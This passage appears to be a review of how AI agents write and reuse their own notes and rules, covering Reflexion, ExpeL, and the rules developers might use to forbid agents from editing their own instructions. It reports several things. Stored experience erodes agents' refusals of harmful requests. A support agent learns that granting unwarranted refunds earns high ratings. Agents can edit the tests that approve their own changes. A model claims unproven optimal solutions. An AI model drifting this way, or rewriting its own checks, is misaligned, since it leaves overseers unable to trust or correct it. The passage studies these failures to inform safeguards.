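# Measured gains from runtime reflection and self-written instructions in AI agents

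## How an agent writes guidance for itself, and what a ban could forbid

Self-written guidance is text or code that an AI agent produces from its own experience and reads back on later attempts or tasks. It can be a note on why an attempt failed, a list of rules, a recorded routine for using a website, or a small program that the agent can call again. It lets an agent improve with practice without retraining the language model, and researchers have built many systems that use it. Other researchers have found that the same text can make an agent less safe. Whether developers should let agents edit their own instructions at all therefore depends partly on how much the editing improves performance.

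### The agent loop and the scaffold

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change when people use it. As Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, the model also keeps nothing from one session to the next by default.

An agent is such a model running in a loop. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025) describe this loop as a short algorithm in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*. A program assembles a context from the user's request and anything kept from earlier tasks. The model then picks an action, which can be a step of reasoning, a call to a tool such as a web browser, or a review of its earlier steps. The program adds the result to the context, and the model picks again until a stopping condition is met.

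The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the memory, the control code, and any skill files, which hold reusable instructions or code for one class of task. Two agents with the same model but different scaffolds can behave quite differently, so an agent can change its own behaviour without retraining, just by changing a file that the loop loads.

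### From one attempt to the next

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent how many orders came in during March. The agent opens the order page, counts 20 rows and answers "20". A checking program marks the answer wrong. The agent rereads its trajectory, the full record of what it saw and did, and finds a "next page" button it ignored. It writes a note: "The order list shows 20 rows per page. Count the rows on every page." The scaffold saves the note. When the owner asks about April, the scaffold includes the note in the model's input, and the agent counts the orders on every page.

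That is the whole cycle: attempt, feedback, reflection, storage, reuse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, put it into symbols. An attempt yields a trajectory *τ* and feedback *r*. From each pair (*τ*, *r*) the agent distils an entry *E* and adds it to a memory *M* = {*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ}. For a new task *x*, the scaffold retrieves the relevant entries *M*(*x*), and the model produces its output from both together:

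*y* = *π*([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

The model *π* does not change as the agent learns. All the learning is stored in *M*, a set of files that somebody can delete, lock or inspect, so a ban is practical.

Some notes last for only one task. In Reflexion (2023), the best-known example, the agent writes a note after each failed attempt before retrying the task. Other systems carry guidance from task to task. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the EvoPathBench benchmark, describes the field as having moved from short-lived notes to lasting ones.

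Lasting guidance is harder to write than a note for one task because it also has to be right about tasks the agent has never seen. "Go through all the pages" is good advice for counting orders but wastes time when the agent needs the newest order, which is at the top of page one. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in an exploratory study. The researchers let an agent write a free-form lesson after each task, added it to memory, and retested the agent on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks it could already solve. The lessons often helped on the similar tasks but could do harm on those that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and errors could build up as the agent stored more lessons.

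In offline adaptation, the agent writes its guidance on practice tasks, and the text doesn't change once the test tasks begin. In online adaptation, the agent keeps revising its guidance after each test task. An online score therefore depends on the order of the test tasks and the feedback the agent gets after each one, neither of which affects an agent whose guidance is fixed.

### Why anyone would want a ban

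The worry is that a bad note, unlike most bad answers, carries over to the next task and can shape later notes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, stress that the text need not be harmful when the agent writes it, because a record that was harmless in one setting becomes a standing instruction in another. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in this way. They simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with no attacker involved. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred the rule that refunds earn high ratings. Its behaviour on the test queries had been stable until then and collapsed at round 60.

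The safety study by Zhao and colleagues has the cleanest measurement. Their agents saved routines from ordinary, harmless web tasks and then faced harmful requests from a benchmark called BrowserART. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without the saved routines and 50% with them. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%, and all seven models in the study got worse on all three safety benchmarks. Because a longer prompt can change a model's behavior by itself, the researchers ran a control that replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of equal length. In the online version of the experiment, GPT-4o reached 51% with its experience and only 38% with the extra instructions, so the increase came from the content of the experience rather than its length. The researchers attribute it to entries that record how to get things done and contain almost nothing about when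 to refuse. Adding records of refusals to the memory limited the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Four forms of ban

A ban is not the only response to this. Shao and colleagues tried simply telling a coding agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself. After three rounds of writing strategies from its own work, the agent's refusal rate on harmful coding requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. The extra instruction brought it back to 66.9%, which is an improvement and still a long way from where it started. Anyone who finds that insufficient has to decide what exactly to forbid, and "no self-editing" could mean at least four different rules:

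1. A total ban. The agent may rethink its approach within an attempt, but no guidance it writes survives into later attempts or tasks.
2. A deployment freeze. The agent may write guidance during practice. The developers fix the text before deployment, and from then on the agent can read it but not change it.
3. An approval rule. The agent may propose edits at any time, and each edit takes effect only after something outside the agent has approved it, whether a test suite, a separate system or a person.
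4. A protected core. The agent cannot touch its goal statement or its system prompt. Its notes stay writable.

Under a total ban, the shop agent starts April with no memory of March's mistake. Under a deployment freeze, it keeps the note about pages if it learned that lesson during practice, but it cannot write a new one when the shop redesigns its website. Under an approval rule, the note takes effect only after it passes a test or the owner approves it. With a protected core, the agent can add the note immediately but can never rewrite the instruction that requires it to answer the owner's questions.

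A deployment freeze corresponds to offline adaptation, so much of the research already tests it. A freeze guarantees that the text stops changing, so developers can examine the version they will deploy. It does not remove the safety problem by itself, since the GPT-4o agent that went from 37% to 50% was working from frozen routines.

Several designs include approval rules. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an agent that can read but not edit its stored files while it solves tasks. A separate phase suggests edits, and the system commits those that pass automated tests or human review. Tang and colleagues automate the decision with a system that applies a lesson provisionally and keeps it only if it raises scores on the intended tasks by a set minimum, fails on no more than a set share of cases chosen to break it, and does little damage to performance on tasks the agent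 already solves. With these checks, 3.6% of the lessons that entered memory were harmful. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a commercial version called "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory. Developers can let the changes apply automatically or review them first.

A rule that requires outside approval for edits is much weaker than it sounds if the agent can change the approval process. In the design by Lin, Lu and colleagues, the tests used to accept or reject an edit are files that the system can edit. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) built an agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and source code, subject to review of every change. The review code is in the same repository that the agent modifies. One setting protects the files that govern the agent, and a more permissive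 setting lets the agent edit those too, again subject to review.

A protected core is the easiest form of ban to switch on. Letta, a platform for agents with lasting memory, keeps an agent's persona in a block of text that the agent can rewrite by default, but a developer can make the block read-only. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar setup, in which a company-wide store might be read-only while the stores for individual users stay writable. Every change is logged and can be rolled back.

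But notes can carry behaviour that the protected text does not call for. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's self-description from cautious to decisive, let it collect memories from users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5.0 points) remained when only the memories were left. The experiment was tiny, with five test tasks and one family of models, and a protected core would have prevented the edit under which the memories formed. The result is still a reason to doubt that locking the goal statement would keep the behaviour from changing.

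### How to read a reported gain

How much performance an agent would lose under any of these rules depends on how much the guidance was helping, and published figures on that can be misleading in several ways.

The size of a reported gain depends on the unit. Zhao and colleagues report GPT-4o's move from 37% to 50% as a rise of 35.1%, which is 13 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the same gain in points gives a larger relative figure when the starting rate is lower. An agent that goes from 2% to 4% has improved by 100% in relative terms but solves two more tasks in every hundred.

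To estimate how much a ban would reduce performance, the useful comparison is with the same model using the same tools but no self-written guidance. Lin and colleagues make two such comparisons on EvoPathBench, which uses simulated trading tasks. The first compares the agent with a twin that never stores anything, and the second tests the trained agent with its stored guidance switched on and off. The two comparisons can disagree. A method called SkillOpt scored 0.763 above the twin (on the benchmark's own scale) on tasks like those it had practised, but it did very slightly better across held-out tasks with its guidance switched off, so the gain is hard to attribute to the guidance. Another method, SkillBoost, scored 1.597 above the twin on the familiar kind of task, and its score on held-out tasks fell by 1.238 without its guidance, as we would expect if the guidance had a real effect.

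Extra attempts can account for an entire gain that seems to come from reflection. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave a GPT-4o-mini agent up to five attempts at each of 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. The agent got 36% right on the first attempt. Retrying raised this to 50% without notes and 49% with notes on its failures. Notes sometimes beat plain retrying. On WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-5.4 nano was given six attempts under each method and solved 39% of tasks by plain retrying and 55% with Reflexion's notes. In the same comparison, GLM-4.7-FlashX solved 50% without notes and 46% with them.

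Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computation, because reflection produces extra text, which raises accuracy by itself. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, corrected for this on mathematics problems. The baseline was the model's most common answer when given the same question repeatedly, with as much text generated in total as the rival method used. In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat the baseline. In ten of them the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. The models were small (up to 7 billion parameters) and received no feedback on whether their answers were correct. The result also bears more on notes for a single task than on lasting guidance, which an agent can write once and reuse many times.

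Finally, the source of the feedback matters. In some experiments the agent learns from an answer key whether it was right. Mirzaei cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that reported gains from self-correction often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. An agent at work rarely has an answer key, though it may have a failed software test or an error message from a website. Without such signals, it must rely on the model's own judgement, which can fail without anyone noticing. The smallest model in Mirzaei's experiment judged its own answer correct on every question, so Reflexion never made a second attempt.

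## Reflexion: notes written between attempts at the same task

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced a method in which an agent writes a note after a failed attempt and reads it on the next. They tested it on household tasks, Wikipedia questions, programming and online shopping. They described it as reinforcement learning in words, with notes replacing the parameter changes that ordinary reinforcement learning makes after each success or failure. Researchers still compare newer methods with Reflexion, including on models released in 2026.

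### How the loop works

Reflexion divides the work among three roles, and one language model can play all of them under different prompts. The actor attempts the task. The evaluator scores the finished trajectory, often with nothing more than pass or fail. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note in plain language. If attempt *t* produces the trajectory *τ*ₜ, one round looks like this:

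*r*ₜ = *M*ₑ(*τ*ₜ)

*s*ₜ = *M*ₛᵣ(*τ*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *mem*)

*mem* ← the last Ω notes of (*mem*, *s*ₜ)

*M*ₑ is the evaluator, *M*ₛᵣ the self-reflection model, *s*ₜ the new note and Ω the maximum number of notes in the memory, *mem*. The actor begins attempt *t* + 1 with *mem* in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω between one and three because of the context limits of models at the time.

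In one Reflexion episode, set in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household rooms, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searches the drawers, then finds a mug and a lamp on desk 1. It picks up the mug but then plans a search for a lamp, although it has just seen one, and walks to desk 2, which has none. It tries twice to switch on a lamp there, and the attempt fails. In its note, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it will go there next time. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

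The note's diagnosis is doubtful. The order of the search was not really the problem, since the agent had both objects within reach and walked away from one of them. The second attempt succeeded because the note gave the lamp's location. That location was still correct because the simulator puts everything back in the same place before each attempt, but the note would be useless in another room.

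### The 2023 results

Reflexion achieved its best result on ALFWorld, where an agent running on GPT-3 tried 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A hand-written rule flagged an attempt as going wrong if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, 22 percentage points better than a baseline that could also start over when an attempt was flagged but wrote no notes. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven attempts. In its failed attempts, the agent often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

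On HotPotQA, the agent searched Wikipedia to answer 100 questions and could retry each one until it failed three times in a row. Accuracy rose from 39% to 51% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003.

The programming experiments worked differently because the agent had no access to the benchmark's own tests. It wrote up to six tests itself, ran its code against them, and reflected if any failed. Shinn and colleagues used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, in Python and in translations into Rust. The baseline was a single attempt.

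| Programming test | Model | One attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | GPT-4 | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | GPT-4 | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode Hard, Python (40 problems) | GPT-4 | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| HumanEval, Python | StarChat-beta | 26% | 26% |

The doubling on LeetCode Hard means three more problems solved. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, did not improve over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction appears only in stronger models.

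The Reflexion paper attributes the fall on MBPP Python to bad tests. Solutions that passed the agent's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, against 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent often submitted faulty code too early. This better explains why the score didn't rise than why it fell, because a baseline with one attempt would have submitted the same faulty code. Unless the gap is due to chance, the agent must also have replaced working code with broken code. This may have happened when correct solutions failed the agent's tests and it tried to repair them. Of the solutions that failed, 59% were correct on MBPP, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

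An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, shows how much the notes depend on the tests. Shinn and colleagues ran it on the 50 hard Rust problems, where GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. With reflections but no tests, the agent solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when to stop and kept editing correct code. With tests but no reflections, it solved 60%, the same as the baseline, because the tests caught errors but the agent's fixes didn't address them. With both, it solved 68%. Eight points is only four problems here, so the pattern is more persuasive than the exact numbers.

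In another ablation, Shinn and colleagues tested whether an agent needs a written lesson or only a memory of what it did. They gave a HotPotQA agent the relevant passages, so that the test covered only its reasoning, and showed it the record of its latest failed attempt. Adding a written reflection raised its score by a further 8 points. Both agents saw the failed attempt, so the extra points came from working out the lesson.

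Reflexion's clear failure was on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four rounds because it showed no sign of improving. The agent's notes were unhelpful, and the researchers concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

### A score that could not fall

Other researchers have reproduced the main gains. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the HotPotQA experiment with GPT-3.5, and the score rose from 32% to 44%. The original table for GPT-3.5 shows the same 12-point gain, from 26% to 38%, though they compare their result with a larger original gain, from 34% to 51%. On HumanEval, GPT-4 went from 81.7% to 89.4% with a single retry. It is harder to determine how much of these gains comes from the notes.

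The scoring on HotPotQA favours any method that retries. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's answer with the true one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. Correct answers stayed in the score, so it could not fall, however bad the notes were. An agent that learns nothing and has an independent 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would still solve about 66% of its questions within three attempts (1 − 0.7³).

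Shinn and colleagues did have a reply to this, since their baseline also retried and never recovered a question it had first got wrong. But that baseline was remarkably poor. In Bai and colleagues' rerun with GPT-4o-mini, plain retrying recovered 14 of the 64 questions the agent had failed at first, and so finished level with Reflexion.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared self-correction with and without an answer key. They used the same 100 questions and the same reflection prompt, but their models answered from memory instead of searching Wikipedia. When they used the answer key to decide whether GPT-4 should try again, its accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, it stayed at 49% after one round of self-correction and dropped to 43% after two. The gap was larger on multiple-choice questions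 about everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answer key and fell to 41.8% after two rounds without it.

A model reviewing its work can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change its answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. An answer key prevents that mistake because the agent reconsiders only the answers it got wrong.

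Ozer and colleagues found that exact-match grading often rejected HotPotQA answers that were right in substance but differed from the key in wording or punctuation. The agent then had to write a note explaining an error it had not made. Reflexion may have "recovered" some questions only by rephrasing answers that were already right.

None of this undermines the ALFWorld result, because the rule that triggered retries used no information about the solution and the baseline could also retry. Retry-until-success scoring is also reasonable when an agent would get the same success signal in real use, as a coding agent does from a test suite. But the baseline needs the same number of attempts, and on HumanEval it had only one.

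*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared published agents, including Reflexion, with a simple retry baseline. The baseline called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests that came with the problem, and raised the randomness of the output slightly each time. Its accuracy on HumanEval did not differ significantly from that of the best published agent tested, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run. In the Rust ablation, by contrast, tests without notes brought no improvement. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference, since the Rust problems were chosen to be hard and Kapoor and colleagues allow that reflection might help on harder programming tasks.

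Reflection also costs money that could pay for more attempts. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, gave several methods the same dollar budget on HumanEval, HotPotQA and an arithmetic puzzle. Asking the model to reason step by step, and asking again after a wrong answer, beat Reflexion on all three. They expected Reflexion to overtake this method on HumanEval with a larger budget, so the result applies more to cheap runs than to the best score Reflexion can reach.

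*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) still uses the old scoring. Its Reflexion baseline, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, gets two attempts and counts as successful if either works.

### Reflection without new information

Later work has mostly supported Huang and colleagues' findings on models that revise their answers without outside feedback. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how models and people revise their own work, and found that on tasks with a right answer, a model's revision behaves like a fresh attempt. The paper's explanation is that seeing its own answer gives a model no information that conflicts with that answer.

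Whether reviewing helps also depends on how likely the model already was to be right. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sorted HotPotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of a model's candidate answers were correct. On medium-difficulty questions, reflection helped when most or all of the candidates were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right. On easy questions, it helped only when most but not all of the candidates were wrong. Without feedback, an agent can't tell which of these situations it is in.

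Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they review their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them on five mathematics benchmarks. Their reviews mostly confirmed their first answer and rarely corrected it, and the improvement in accuracy came mainly from better first answers. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks and found that pass rates rose after reflection, but that the models repeated their original kind of failure 85% of the time. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Results from two of the reflection prompts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a bare instruction to retry.

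### Reflection with feedback, on current models

The most informative recent test, reported in *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses a programming benchmark with unusually good feedback. Cheng and colleagues asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write programs that solve large optimisation problems by splitting them into smaller ones. An AI judge read each program to check that it used the prescribed method. Each model tried 81 problems, and 119 of the 972 first attempts failed. The models then retried each failed problem in two ways. In one, the model started again from the original task. In the other, it read its failed code, the output and any explanation from the judge, then wrote advice for itself before trying again.

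One retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119 failures, compared with 67 for starting over. The lead shrank with more attempts, and after ten the totals were 117 and 110. Across all retries, 66% succeeded with reflection and 39% without.

Reflection worked much better when the feedback explained what was wrong. When the judge had rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the model learned only that its result was not good enough, reflection repaired 25 of 64 failures. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, often declared its solutions optimal without proving it, and on one problem it did so in all ten fresh attempts. With the judge's explanation, it fixed the fault on the second attempt.

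That one habit accounts for much of the overall lead. If unproven claims of optimality count as passes, the advantage after one retry falls from 27 pairs to 8. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures mostly came with vague feedback, had solved 76 problems after three attempts without reflection and 75 with it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem on the first attempt, so they had nothing to reflect on. The comparison is also confounded because the retries with reflection received the old code and the judge's explanation, while the fresh attempts received neither. Some of the gain attributed to reflection may come from passing on that material.

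Results are mixed on tasks that give less informative feedback. Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retrying on three 2026 models, using WebShop and a set of small web-page tasks called MiniWoB. Reflexion did better in four of the six combinations and worse in two. Only the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop was clearly larger than chance. Reflexion had failed on WebShop in 2023, so this gain fits the idea that stronger models write more useful notes. However, GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with notes on both sets of tasks.

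They also returned to ALFWorld, this time with GPT-4o-mini and six attempts. The agent solved 76.1% of the tasks with notes and 74.6% without, so the 22-point advantage of 2023 had nearly disappeared. The agent with notes solved 15 tasks that the other missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Bai and colleagues think a note can lead an agent to a useful correction or keep it committed to a wrong explanation of the failure. In runs where the scaffold hid the notes at random, the agent made an exact repeat of its failed actions 38% of the time when it could not see the notes and 11% when it could. No exact repeat succeeded, but most of the changed attempts failed too.

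In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Reflexion on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a baseline for their training method. With Reflexion, the model's average score over five tool-use benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 44.7, but its score on one of them, VitaBench, fell from 11.4 to 6.8.

### Which bans would stop it

Reflexion's notes disappear when the task ends. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) treats this as a weakness, because a mistake the agent fixes in one episode can return in the next. But it is also a safety advantage, because a bad note can spoil the remaining attempts at one task but cannot become a standing policy the way the customer service agent's rule about refunds did.

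A total ban would still forbid Reflexion, because its notes pass from one attempt to the next. The agent could retry without notes, so it would lose only the improvement the notes add. On ALFWorld, that improvement was 22 points for GPT-3 and 1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini. On the web tasks, GLM-4.7-FlashX would have done slightly better under the ban.

A total ban would not cover notes that an agent writes and uses within a single attempt. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) built a version of Reflexion in which the agent reflects after a bad step and then continues the same attempt. On 250 smart-home tasks, five of the six models scored between 0.2 and 1.1 points lower with these reflections than without them. The margin of error was about 6 points, so the notes made no detectable difference.

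A deployment freeze, read literally, also rules out Reflexion. Practice beforehand cannot replace it, because training in other rooms would not tell the agent that this lamp is on desk 1. Developers who want a freeze for safety reasons could reasonably exempt notes that the scaffold deletes at the end of each task. A freeze does permit reflection during practice, and a later system, ExpeL, uses this to gather the experience from which it writes lasting rules.

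An approval rule would allow the notes but make them awkward to use. An agent with 12 attempts can write 11 notes on a single task, and a person would have to read each one before the next attempt could begin. An automatic check would be faster, but the obvious way to test a note about one task is to try the task again, which the agent was about to do anyway.

A protected core doesn't interfere with Reflexion if the notes are outside the protected text. However, the scaffold in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* adds the agent's reflection to the system prompt before the second attempt, so locking the system prompt would disable reflection until the developers moved the notes elsewhere.

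Any ban must also specify whether a record counts as guidance. A rule against notes might still allow the scaffold to show the agent its last failed attempt unedited, or to pass on a judge's explanation word for word. In the HotPotQA ablation, an agent with only the raw record did 8 points worse than one that had also written a reflection. On the hard Rust problems, test results without a written reflection produced no improvement. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison in DecompGym, where the judge's explanation already identifies the fault and the model may have little left to work out.

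## ExpeL: rules learned in practice and fixed before the test

Reflexion's notes help only with the task at hand. ExpeL, short for "experiential learning", turns experience from practice tasks into rules for tasks the agent has never seen. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare their agent to a student who works through practice problems several times and then sits the exam once. The agent writes no rules during the test, so its score shows what an agent can gain from self-written guidance that is fixed before deployment.

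### From practice to a rule list

In the first stage, the agent works through a set of practice tasks. When it fails, it writes a Reflexion note and tries again, up to three times. The scaffold records every attempt. A task that the agent first fails and then solves is especially useful because it yields two trajectories with the same goal but different outcomes.

In the second stage, a language model reads these records and builds a list of rules, starting from nothing. Sometimes it compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and looks for the mistake. At other times it reads up to eight successes at different tasks and looks for good habits they share. After each reading it can make up to four changes to the list:

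- ADD puts in a new rule with an importance count of 2.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by 1.
- UPVOTE endorses a rule and raises its count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE marks a rule as contradictory or redundant and lowers its count by 1.

The scaffold deletes any rule whose count reaches zero, so two downvotes remove a new rule unless a later reading supports it. ExpeL uses counts because even a successful attempt can contain bad moves, which the model might mistake for the reason the attempt succeeded.

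One of the 20 rules for ALFWorld, the household simulation, is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner than in a cabinet. In one test task, the agent without rules searched the countertops, cabinets and drawers for a pan and failed. The ExpeL agent went to the stove and found the pan on the second burner. The voting left some repetition, though, as two of the 13 rules for HotpotQA, the Wikipedia questions, give almost the same advice about keeping track of the things being compared.

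In the last stage, the agent gets one attempt at each test task. The scaffold puts the whole rule list into the prompt, along with the successful practice trajectories that most resemble the new task. Both the list and the store of trajectories stay fixed during the test.

### What the rules and the examples added

GPT-3.5 did the tasks and GPT-4 wrote the rules. The baseline was a GPT-3.5 agent given a fixed set of example trajectories and built on ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Zhao and colleagues call their procedure four-fold validation and describe it as practising on half of the tasks, testing on the other half, and then swapping the halves. They used 100 HotpotQA questions, 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 WebShop requests.

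| Test | ReAct | Rules only | Retrieved examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers | 28% | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ALFWorld, completed tasks | 40% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| WebShop, average reward (0 to 1) | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.701 |

The gains of 11 points on HotpotQA and 19 on ALFWorld are easier to trust than most of Reflexion's, because the agent had one attempt and no answer key during the test. On WebShop, the reward, which gives partial credit for buying something close to the requested product, barely moved. The agent bought exactly the right product 37% of the time with rules only and 38% with examples only. Reflexion, which could retry, did better on WebShop.

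Rules mattered more for answering questions (HotpotQA), and examples mattered more for household tasks (ALFWorld), where the agent can often copy a procedure that worked before. The effect of a ban would therefore depend on its wording. If developers banned the agent's rules but let the scaffold show it records of past successes, the agent would lose 8 points on HotpotQA and only 4 on ALFWorld.

The HotpotQA gain came from practice, not from a longer prompt. When GPT-4 derived the rules from only the fixed examples, with no practice, the agent did no better than the baseline. Practice without retries helped, and practice with retries helped more. The past successes used as examples also had to be relevant. On ALFWorld, the agent scored 42.5% when the scaffold picked them at random.

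Some of the HotpotQA gain may come from the agent guessing more often. One rule is that, after several failed searches, the answer may be in what the agent has already read. When asked about a basketball player nicknamed "Scat", the baseline agent reported that no information was available. The ExpeL agent went back to a player it had found earlier, assumed he was the right one, and answered correctly. HotpotQA scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance, so this rule can only help the score. In a job where wrong answers do harm, a reviewer who had to approve the rules might well remove this one.

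### Hand-written rules against the agent's own

Under a total ban, people could still write rules for the agent. Zhao and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, using rules they wrote after studying the agent's mistakes during practice. They also varied how the model wrote its own rules.

| Source of the rules | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rules or retrieved examples (ReAct) | 28% |
| GPT-4, from practice attempts and Reflexion notes | 29% |
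| The researchers | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, from practice attempts | 32% |
| GPT-4, from practice attempts (standard ExpeL) | 39% |

GPT-3.5, the model taking the test, answered seven more questions in 100 correctly with the standard rules, which GPT-4 wrote, than with the researchers' rules. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learned rules are better than hand-written ones. But the advantage appeared only when GPT-4 wrote the rules. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, it scored 32%, the same as with the researchers' list. A ban on agents editing their own instructions might not cover the GPT-4 version, since a different model did the editing.

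The hand-written rules may have helped even less than they appear to in the table. The paper describes these agents as variants of ExpeL, which implies that they kept the retrieved examples. If so, the fair baseline is the 31% the agent scored with examples only, and the rules added one percentage point.

The researchers' list shows why, since much of it addresses mistakes that the agent was hardly making. Four of its ten rules tell the agent to stay within its interface: take one action at a time, don't invent new actions, don't ask a user or an expert for help, and don't expect any source besides Wikipedia. But the baseline agent averaged 0.0 invalid actions per question in the test, by the paper's count. The list has some search advice too, while GPT-4's rules are mostly search advice, such as splitting a complicated question into simpler queries or rephrasing a query that finds nothing.

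One set of human rules is a poor measure of what people could write. The people who invented the competing method wrote these rules, and the paper reports no attempt to test and improve them. Developers who were serious about a ban would test and improve their rules, and they could borrow good ideas from an agent's list if the ban allowed it. The 32% is best read as a low estimate of what human rules can achieve. SkillsBench, a later benchmark, tests human-written instructions much more directly.

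The 29% result suggests that building rules on an agent's notes is risky. Adding the agent's reflections to the evidence removed almost all of the gain, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that false statements in the reflections misled GPT-4. For instance, a general rule drawn from the ALFWorld note about the mug and the lamp would omit the lamp's location and keep only the doubtful diagnosis.

### Taking the rules to a different task

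Zhao and colleagues also tested whether rules from HotpotQA could help with FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4 read the HotpotQA rules and a few worked FEVER examples, then condensed the rules into a paragraph of advice. With this paragraph, the agent's accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. When GPT-4 rewrote the rules without the FEVER examples, accuracy reached only 65%.

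The agent had no past FEVER successes to retrieve, so the advice must account for the gain. It is less clear whether practice on HotpotQA contributed, because the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 might have written equally good advice from the FEVER examples alone. The advice was fixed before the test, so a deployment freeze would preserve the full seven-point gain.

### Adding retries to frozen rules

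One experiment on ALFWorld gives a rough idea of how much performance an agent loses when it can't learn during deployment. Zhao and colleagues let the agent retry its failed test tasks with Reflexion notes, but kept its rules and stored examples fixed.

| Agent | First attempt | 1 retry | 2 retries | 3 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with Reflexion | 40.3% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| ExpeL, examples only, with retries | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 60.4% |
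| ExpeL with Reflexion | 59.0% | 60.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Reflection raised the success rate by 14 points for the baseline agent, which had no rules or retrieved examples, and by 5 points for the full ExpeL agent. Of the 134 tasks, the ExpeL agent solved 25 more than the baseline before any reflection, and another seven after three rounds of it. With guidance learned in practice and fixed before the test, the ExpeL agent solved more tasks in one attempt than Reflexion did in four.

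Even the seven tasks are probably an overestimate of what the notes contributed, because no control group retried without notes. However, the experiment did not let the agent add a rule after one test task and use it on the next, which a freeze also forbids. Such rules might have helped more than notes that are discarded when the task ends.

### Later tests with newer models

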